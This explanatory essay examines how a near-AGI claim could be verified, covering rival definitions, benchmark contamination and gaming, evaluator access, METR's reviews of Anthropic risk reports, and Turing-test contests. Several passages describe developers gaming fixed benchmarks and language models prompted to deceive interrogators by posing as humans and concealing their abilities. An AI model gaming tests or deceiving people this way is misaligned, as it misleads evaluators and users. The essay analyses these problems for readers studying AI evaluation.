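# Recognising a near-AGI system: verification, consensus and the search for a common measure of progress

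## What is a near-AGI system, and who would have to recognise it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is built or tuned for one kind of task, such as playing chess. The exact definition of AGI is disputed, and there is no generally accepted test for it. A near-AGI system is one close enough to the human level that informed people disagree about whether it is AGI.

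A company may correctly believe it has built a near-AGI system and still be unable to prove it. Outsiders have no shared standard of proof for deciding whether to believe the company. The difficulty comes partly from the term "artificial general intelligence", which first appeared in a paper about war and became common as the title of a book.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated arms production would destabilise any standoff between equally matched powers. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or planning a battle. They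 did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

The people who spread the term had not read that paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a better title in "2002 or so". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001. The term "strong AI" already existed, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people building existing systems, and philosophers were using "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about the new term,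 because no real intelligence is totally general.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers at the time thought projects like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had pulled the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines. The term "AGI" was meant to bring it back. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, remembers the word as "a pejorative" used to separate researchers seen as doing meaningful work from everyone else, even though the supposedly lesser work on games later helped the whole field. The term therefore carried a judgement of worth from early on, which probably makes arguments about it harder to settle.

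### Four kinds of definition

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition means measuring performance at paid work, but the charter doesn't specify which tasks count or how much is "most".

A cognitive definition compares the system with a person's mind instead of a person's output. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They assess this with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and state that their definition is about human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

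ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks begun by the researcher François Chollet, defines an AGI as a system that can learn new skills as efficiently as a human. Its *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence, on the grounds that a developer can make a system skilled at a given task by training it on enough data. Such skill is useful, but it is poor evidence of how the system will handle a problem its developers did not foresee.

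Occupational definitions set the bar at whole jobs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about milestones including "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Another milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", was defined in almost the same words but covered every task. Although the definitions were so similar, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. The survey dates from 2023 and is too old to be a guide to timing, but the 69-year gap is still instructive. Grace and colleagues could not explain it, but they suggest it may be an effect of framing, or that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

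The differences are easiest to see with an imagined system. Suppose a company builds one that drafts contracts, writes software, keeps accounts and handles customers, all without supervision and better than the people who now do those jobs, and that this work makes up 60% of all paid work by value. The system has no body, remembers nothing of one day's work on the next, and needs thousands of rounds of an unfamiliar card game to play as well as a child does after ten. Its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, a pattern researchers call a jagged profile.

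This system is AGI under OpenAI's wording. It is not AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, who count the storage of new long-term memories as one of ten core abilities, or for ARC Prize, because it learns too slowly. It also fails the occupational definition because it cannot do an electrician's job. If its memory and learning were repaired, and it had the other abilities of an ordinary educated adult but only the office skills of a bright graduate in the first week of a job, it would pass the cognitive and learning-based definitions and fail the economic one.

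*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight. The paper's more durable claim is that three prominent proposals for measuring AGI measure three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

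### Verification, consensus and the missing map

It would help if the field picked a definition, but the company with the office system would still face three problems, and solving one would not solve the others.

Verification means checking whether the evidence supports the claim. Even if everyone accepts the economic definition, somebody still has to find out whether the system outperforms accountants over a working year, with messy records and clients who change their minds, or only on the examples in the company's demonstration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that a new capability is likely to exist first inside the company that developed it. They also doubt that laboratory tests can establish broad real-world abilities the way they establish narrow ones.

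Good evidence for the claim does not guarantee consensus, because other people still have to accept it. Sarma and colleagues found that people who share a training, an employer and a body of evidence can still disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a panel where one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither the president of OpenAI nor the chief executive of Nvidia named a definition or a test when they announced AGI's arrival in September 2026. Aguilera Briones expects disagreement to persist whatever new evidence appears, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people differ over what deserves it. That seems too pessimistic about a system that could do everything people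 do, but more convincing about a near-AGI system, which has real weaknesses that people can weigh differently.

There are no agreed milestones on the way to AGI. If the office system falls short, we have no agreed way to tell whether it is halfway there or nearly there, or whether it is ahead of a rival that learns quickly but writes bad contracts. Burnell and colleagues state that "there is no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI, and offer their own as a starting point. Shared milestones would be useful even to people who never agree on what counts as AGI, since they could still agree that one system had passed a milestone and another had not.

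### Who needs a verdict, and for what

Rival developers may need a way to recognise a near-AGI system before AGI exists. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. To act on that promise, OpenAI would have to judge how close a competitor's unfinished system was to AGI, which requires a measure of progress as well as a test for AGI itself. Researchers outside the companies have a scientific interest in knowing whether an approach has worked and what remains to be done.

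Investors in AGI want to know whether what they are paying for is real. WFTV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports a count by the investment site The Motley Fool of 29 companies that have used AGI language in filings to the US securities regulator since 2023. The count does not show whether these companies mean the same thing by AGI.

When a contract depends on AGI, a verdict that it has arrived can transfer property from one company to another. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft held certain exclusive rights until AGI, and an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. The clause was defunct by April 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote up its history.

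Governments mostly need warning. A US defence law enacted in December 2025 set up a committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI development and plan for systems such as AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The law does not define AGI, as Lawfare observed, so the committee has to choose a definition or work without one. That choice is likely to affect its advice. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

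If the public needs a verdict at all, it needs one for decisions about schooling and careers. In the blog post *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the educator Bauschard (2026) argues that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition of AGI. This is one person's opinion, but it's reasonable, and it applies to many workers as well as to schools.

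A contract partner wants a yes or no that would hold up in court, while a defence planner would accept a rough probability if it came early enough. A single certificate of AGI would probably not satisfy both.

### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from tests. A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. For example, a university might write 100 puzzles about railway timetables. Each puzzle gives a page of departures and a list of delays, and the solver earns one point for finding the earliest possible arrival.

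The university gives the same puzzles to 300 adults so that it can compare the scores with human performance. Their average score, 80, is the human baseline. It depends heavily on who the adults are, since railway clerks would do better than people who never take trains. For general cognitive tests, Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, working under the same conditions as the AI.

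A model needs software to show it the timetable, collect its answer, and determine whether it gets a calculator, a place for notes or a second attempt at the test. Testers call this software the harness. The same model might score 70 with a bare harness and 88 with one that lets it keep notes. Real gaps can be larger. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that the intelligence one attributes to a model then depends on the software around it.

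A year later a new model scores 96 on the timetable puzzles, but its training data included a forum where people had been posting the answers, a problem known as contamination. To measure the effect, the university writes 50 new puzzles of the same difficulty and keeps them within the testing team. The model scores 78 on this private test set, so about 18 points of its public score came from having seen the material before.

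A private set does not catch every form of gaming, which means passing a test by methods that do not carry over to other tasks. A developer could generate a million timetable puzzles, train a model on them, and get a high score on both sets with a model that still can't plan a journey by bus. If the university had presented its puzzles as a measure of planning in general, this result would count against their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

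Eventually all the leading systems score between 97 and 99, so the benchmark no longer separates them. This is called saturation, and according to Sarma and colleagues it often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. The university can write harder puzzles, but then nobody can directly compare the new scores with the old ones.

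## Why can a developer not simply demonstrate that a system is general?

Generality is harder to demonstrate than a narrow skill because it is a claim about tasks that nobody has set yet. For narrow AI, a demonstration is usually enough. If a developer says its program plays chess better than any person, a match against the world champion would largely settle the question. A company that believes it has built a near-AGI system could publicly test it on hundreds of varied tasks, publish every result, and let critics bring their own tasks, but the results would cover only the tasks that were tried.

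### A finite test of an unlimited claim

The office system imagined earlier drafts contracts and keeps accounts. Suppose its developer tests it on 300 jobs drawn at random from an accounting firm's records, and it does them all correctly. Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 jobs, the bound is about 1%.

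If a system fails each job with probability p, it gets through n jobs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the rule. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 jobs without a failure, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 jobs without a failure.

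This assumes that the jobs are drawn independently. If the 300 jobs were 30 near-copies of each of ten tax returns, and the system either could or couldn't do a given kind of return, the developer would have only ten independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 26%.

A careful tester can arrange independent draws, but deciding what to draw from is much harder. The 1% bound holds for the population the developer sampled, which is one firm's past work. It does not apply to contract law, hospital rosters, or the same firm's accounts after a change in the tax code. Even if everyone agreed that the kinds of work in the sample make up 80% of what a general system should be able to do, a clean record would still be compatible with an overall failure rate of about 21%, because the system might fail at everything in the remaining 20%.

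Nobody agrees on how to calculate the 80% either. An economic definition of AGI suggests weighting tasks by what people pay for them, and a cognitive definition by the mental abilities they draw on. A definition based on learning would exclude any task the developer had prepared the system for.

Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, summarised a 2008 workshop that faced this problem. They regarded generality as one of the main differences between research on human-level systems and the rest of AI, and noted that the field had no measures of how diverse a set of tasks is. Without one, a tester can't tell whether 300 tasks test 300 abilities or the same ability 300 times. They also wanted breadth within each subject, so a system competent at chess should be able to teach the game, comment on a match and play variants. They expected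 a human-level system to be competent at many things and optimal at few, so a tester should not require a flawless record. But once a tester allows some failures, people can argue about how many to allow as well as which tasks count.

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that a general-purpose system also has to cope with tasks its designers did not foresee. Nobody can draw a random sample from tasks that nobody has thought of. A tester can partly address this by asking outsiders to write new tasks after the developer has finished the system, but this only samples from the tasks those outsiders think of. Bieger and colleagues conclude that looking for a single test, or even a standard battery of tests, is "futile". They instead want a theory of what makes tasks complex or similar to one another, which evaluators could use to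 build a test for a particular system and purpose. They did not have such a theory, and admitted that most of their questions still lacked good answers.

Learning makes the sampling problem worse. Bieger and colleagues write a system's performance as P(X, A, K), where X is the task, A is the system and K is what the system knows at the time. A test measures performance at one value of K. If the office system keeps learning after the test, K changes, and the 1% bound applies only to the system as it was when tested. The developer could run the test for months instead of hours, but Laird and colleagues expected such trials to be extremely difficult, because the longer a system runs, the more its behaviour depends on its particular history.

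### How much a pass should change a sceptic's mind

Passing a set of tasks is persuasive evidence that a system is general only if systems that are not general tend to fail them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. In an invented example, a sceptic thinks that 5% of companies claiming to have a general system are right, and that a general system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. On these figures, 500 out of 10,000 such claims would be true, and 475 of those 500 systems would pass.

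Now suppose a system without general ability passes 2% of the time. Of the 9,500 false claims, 190 also lead to a pass. General systems then account for 475 of the 665 passes, so a pass should raise the sceptic's belief from 5% to 71%. But if systems without general ability pass half the time, 4,750 of them pass, and the sceptic's belief should rise only to 9%.

The general system performs equally well in both cases. The cases differ in how easily another kind of system could have earned the same score, which the developer's demonstration doesn't show. Gaming and contamination both make the score easier for such a system to earn. A sceptic who can't rule them out has to assume a figure between 2% and 50%, and can reasonably remain unconvinced.

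The same arithmetic helps explain why a test may not bring people closer to agreement. For an optimist who starts at 50%, a pass on the hard-to-game test would raise the estimate to 98%, compared with 71% for the sceptic. A pass on the easy test would put the optimist at 66% and the sceptic at 9%, further apart than they were at the start.

More tests would help if each gave separate evidence. Ten independent passes on easy tests would raise the sceptic's confidence from 5% to about 97%. But a developer who has trained a model for one public benchmark has probably trained it for the others too, and in that case ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

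Researchers worried about this well before large language models. Laird and colleagues divided a system into its fixed machinery, the knowledge its builders programmed in, and the knowledge it had learned. They feared that good behaviour could reflect "clever engineering of the content" more than any property of the system. A US Air Force programme that had compared four designs on a few tasks in a single domain showed how hard it is to control for what the builders put in.

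Today's models draw the content of their answers mostly from training data, and even the developer may not know everything in that data. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the answers were already in print. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the episode and reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems. Earlier papers contained 14 of them. A correct answer to one of those 14 is weak evidence that a model can do original mathematics, because the model may have found the answer in its training data or in a search.

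Laird and colleagues suggested measuring what goes into a system as well as what comes out, for example how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering it needs before it can do a new task. This seems like the right remedy, because if the office system learned to plan hospital rosters from a manual and a week of practice, without an engineer's help, a sceptic would have trouble explaining that as preparation for the test. But the developer would have to prove that no engineer had helped, using records that outsiders do not normally see.

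### Block's lookup table and Dennett's reply

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of good behaviour could be enough. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass a one-hour version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person. The machine's programmers write down every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line.

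Block's machine is built to give a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, so two systems could behave identically while only one was intelligent.

Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and speaks 30 times in the hour. Even with a single stored reply to each remark, the table would have to hold 10^90 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block knew this but did not think it mattered, because his argument was about what the word "intelligence" means and only required the machine to be possible in principle.

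In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Daniel Dennett argued that the Turing test can be a good quick probe even if a machine that could never be built would fool it. No machine that people could build would have enough storage to hold replies for every possible conversation. A machine that passed a severe test with no limits on the subject would therefore have to work out its replies, and whatever let it do that should be useful for a great many other tasks.

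Dennett compared this to a test for great cities. A city passes if a visitor on a random day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Plenty of great cities would fail, but almost any place that passes will have much else to offer. Dennett noticed that a small town could cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a chef and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but the test still works because hardly any town would go to the trouble.

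AI developers do have a reason to cheat on tests, since a high score can bring in customers and investment. The tests they face are also far easier to cheat on than an open conversation. Block's machine is impossible when the judge can ask anything, but a table of answers to a public benchmark with 300 questions would fit on a few sheets of paper. Training a model on close imitations of the questions could work nearly as well as storing the answers. Dennett's reply therefore seems right about severe, unpredictable, open-ended tests, but it gives little reason to trust a score on a fixed set of questions that the developer could see in advance.

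Block's point is useful even to people who only care about what a system can do, because knowing how a system produces its answers helps predict how it will do on untested tasks. An accountant's client would not mind if correct accounts came from a lookup table, but would still want to know, because a table fails on any case that is not in it.

### Secrecy, and two results from December 2026

A developer accused of having built something like a lookup table could respond by publishing the system's training data, training methods and weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its behaviour. Few companies would do this with their best model, because anyone with the weights could run it and anyone who knew the methods would have a start on building a rival. If the system is close to AGI, its developer also has to consider what thieves or hostile governments would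 do with it. The reasons for secrecy therefore get stronger as the system gets more capable, so a company may be less willing to share its evidence if its claim is true.

Sometimes a system produces a result that outsiders can check. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem under the name of its model, Claude. A linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space always maps at least one line into itself, which helps mathematicians break the transformation down into simpler pieces. The problem asks whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a natural infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

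Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anyone can run the check without having access to Claude or trusting Anthropic. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the proof from the published files within four days and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. Before machine checking, a claim about this problem could stay in doubt for years. The mathematician Per Enflo posted a paper in 2023 arguing for the opposite answer, and other mathematicians had not validated it when Claude's proof appeared.

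Machine checking works even on proofs that no person has read. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. People still have to read the theorem's formal statement, because a checker can't determine whether it matches what the accompanying paper claims. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the formal statement and found that it does concern Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer was no for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about those would only have repeated a known result.

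The theorem is therefore settled, but a checker can't establish who found the proof. For that we rely on Anthropic's account, which there is no particular reason to doubt. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the history from the paper's closing note. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a related and more modest question. Claude changed the construction in an important way, coupling copies of the same block with small perturbations where OpenAI had kept the blocks separate. An internal research model obtained the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work, so this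 takes nothing away from the theorem, but it matters when judging how much the model could have done alone.

The proof also does not show how many other problems the model attempted. If a model had a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and its developer tried it on 200 of them, it would solve at least one 87% of the time. A sceptic about generality therefore needs to know the number of failures as well as successes. For an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic released detailed transcripts of Claude's process and mentioned that Claude was sceptical of its own finding until it received "some encouraging prompts". Such disclosure lets outsiders judge how much people helped, but even complete transcripts of one mathematical success would not show whether the model could run a warehouse or learn a card game.

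The other case from that week was much more secretive. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on 2 December that three US agencies had warned of "recent discoveries" by AI companies affecting some cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it.

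In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries.

Secrecy is easy to justify here because a published method could help attackers, but it leaves the public relying on testimony. Whitehouse's testimony is strong evidence, since his agency employs people who can judge such a claim and has little to gain by flattering an AI company. Both companies also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to do that much work to support a bluff, so it shows that they believe the weaknesses are real,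 though they could still be mistaken.

Outsiders can reasonably accept that the weaknesses are real, but they know less about the models involved than they do in the invariant subspace case. The joint statement attributes the findings to researchers who were testing models, and does not explain how much of the work the models did. A model that found a weakness overnight from a one-line request would be very different from one that assisted experts for months. Without the methods and timelines, outsiders cannot tell which is closer to what happened, or how many attempts failed. As with the theorem, success in one mathematical field is limited evidence of a system's ability to do the other things people do.

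A developer can't supply a proof that a system will cope with tasks nobody has set, so outsiders have to examine the system itself to assess a claim of AGI. A mathematical result, by contrast, can persuade people who know nothing about its origin, because proofs are often much easier to check than to find.

### What outside evaluators can establish

How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. With black-box access, they can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but not its internal workings. Bieger and colleagues consider this the fairest way to compare different systems, including machines with people, because it treats them all alike.

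An evaluator with black-box access can check for contamination with a private test set, as the university did with its timetable puzzles, and can collect a human baseline. This is already much better than a developer's demonstration, and it makes the sceptic's 50% figure harder to defend.

An evaluator with only black-box access cannot see how many earlier versions failed, what the system was trained on, or whether the developer is running the same model for the evaluator as for its customers. If the developer also controls the harness, the evaluator may not know how much of the score is due to the model. Test questions are also hard to keep private when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. After the first run, the evaluator must either trust the developer not to keep the questions or write new ones.

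Deeper access can fill some of the gaps. An evaluator with the training data could search it for the test questions and close copies of them. They could use complete logs to count the failed attempts and the times people stepped in to help. With the weights and enough computing power, they could run the model independently, train it on an unfamiliar skill, and measure how quickly it learned. Bieger and colleagues add that looking inside a system can help find its weak points and assess whether it understands what it is doing.

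This is the best available answer to the worry that a system without general ability could have passed, but it does not remove the sampling problem. Nobody has identified a feature inside a model that would show that it is general, so even an evaluator who could see everything inside the model would have to choose some tasks and leave out others.

A developer can also show confidential evidence to a trusted outsider. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, an unredacted copy of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR commented on what the public version left out and found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

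METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. After reading non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Neither review was about generality, but the same arrangement could work for a claim of AGI, whether the reviewer is an organisation like METR or a formal panel. Most people would never see the evidence and would have to trust the reviewer, as they had to trust Whitehouse about the cryptography. METR's critical review is reassuring here, because a favourable finding should raise the sceptic's 5% only if the reviewer would have published an unfavourable one.

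## What happened when machines passed the tests named in advance?

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, and in 2025 researchers reported that language models had passed a standard version of the Turing test. Serious people had once treated both feats as signs of general intelligence, yet neither result persuaded the field that a machine had it. Some observers blame critics who will never give a machine credit. Others think a machine can pass both tests without general intelligence. The record mostly suggests that the tests were weaker than people had thought, though the complaint about critics is partly true.

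### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described an "imitation game" in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later versions drop the question of sex and have a machine and a person both claim to be the human.

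Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He was forecasting a good but imperfect player, since a perfect one would reduce that chance to 50%. Contest organisers later turned the forecast into a pass mark of fooling 30% of the judges.

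Turing explained what success in the game would show by comparing it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine why its sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Turing thought few people would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no good reason not to extend it to such a machine. He accepted that failure would prove much less, because a machine might think very differently from a person.

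Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, notes that Turing wanted the machine to learn to converse, a condition most later contests dropped. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that arranging the machine's education to produce an intended structure automatically would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves regards the game as a thought experiment. Blay Whitby goes further in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, writing that Turing was always careful to call it a game. That isn't quite right, since the 1950 paper twice calls it "our test", which gives some support to the people who later ran it as an actual test.

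### Contests that rewarded tricks

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up a prize for programs that could play Turing's game, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who was a referee, recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers knew no program could survive an open conversation, so they restricted each one to a single topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Equipment failures left only two human participants alongside six programs, and each conversation lasted about seven minutes.

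The ten judges gave 60 verdicts on the programs and mistook a program for a person in eight of them. Five of those mistakes were about a program by Joseph Weintraub, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". By the 30% standard, it had fulfilled Turing's forecast nine years early, and Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing test. It worked mainly by repeating the judge's own words with the pronouns switched. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because they thought no human would know so much.

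Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding a loophole, which was that nonsense is a correct answer when a program's topic is whimsy. After the contest, he asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program, and both of Weintraub's suggestions broke the rules. Shieber's larger complaint was that a prize helps only when its goal is just beyond current technology. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner would put springs on his shoes, and the next year's entrants would build bigger springs, because nobody could invent the wing in a year.

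Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the test, which people had discussed for decades without running. He had a point, because nobody had predicted the verdict on the Shakespeare enthusiast. But the contest ran until 2019 without any program winning the prize reserved for an unrestricted test, and it led the public to associate Turing's idea with chatbots.

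In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford attacked the design of the test as well as the contest. They pointed out that a machine passes when the judge fails to detect a difference, which might mean only that the judge asked poor questions. They also objected that the test doesn't measure partial progress, and that half of all people would fail it because one of the two players must lose. A winning machine would need to hide any superhuman talent and constantly deceive the judge, so researchers who aimed to pass the test would be building "an artificial con artist".

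The most widely reported case came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in London by convincing ten of thirty judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in a second language, which excused ignorance and odd grammar. Shieber had described the same trick two decades earlier, when a judge in Boston gave a program posing as a seven-year-old the benefit of the doubt. The sample was also so small that a program that fooled only a quarter of judges in the long run would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five.

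### The three-party study

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a much better experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a paper they first circulated in 2025. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through an online service, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

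Researchers gave the leading models one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

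| System | 5 minutes, persona prompt | 5 minutes, minimal prompt | 15 minutes, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA (takes no prompt) | 23% | | 17% |

This design partly answers the objection about failing to detect a difference. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they weren't just guessing. They also judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, so they did detect a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The result, which fulfilled Turing's forecast about 25 years late, also held in 15-minute games with 205 new participants, so it doesn't depend on a very short conversation.

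These results count against the Turing test as a measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, but its win rate doubled when the prompt described what sort of person to imitate. GPT-4o could write software and translate between dozens of languages, yet it did no better than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't undermine the pass, because every system needs some instructions and further training could produce the same behaviour without a prompt. This reasonably defends the claim that the models can imitate people, but it gives less support to the claim that imitation shows intelligence. The researchers themselves suggest that the test now measures "humanlikeness". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what appearing human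 would take. Turing might also have objected to the coaching, since the researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

The interrogators' questions help explain the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected questions about arithmetic, chess and poetry. When interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than usual. Turing had foreseen that a machine would need to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified. To pass, a near-AGI system with uneven abilities would have to hide everything it does better than people, so an honest one would fail.

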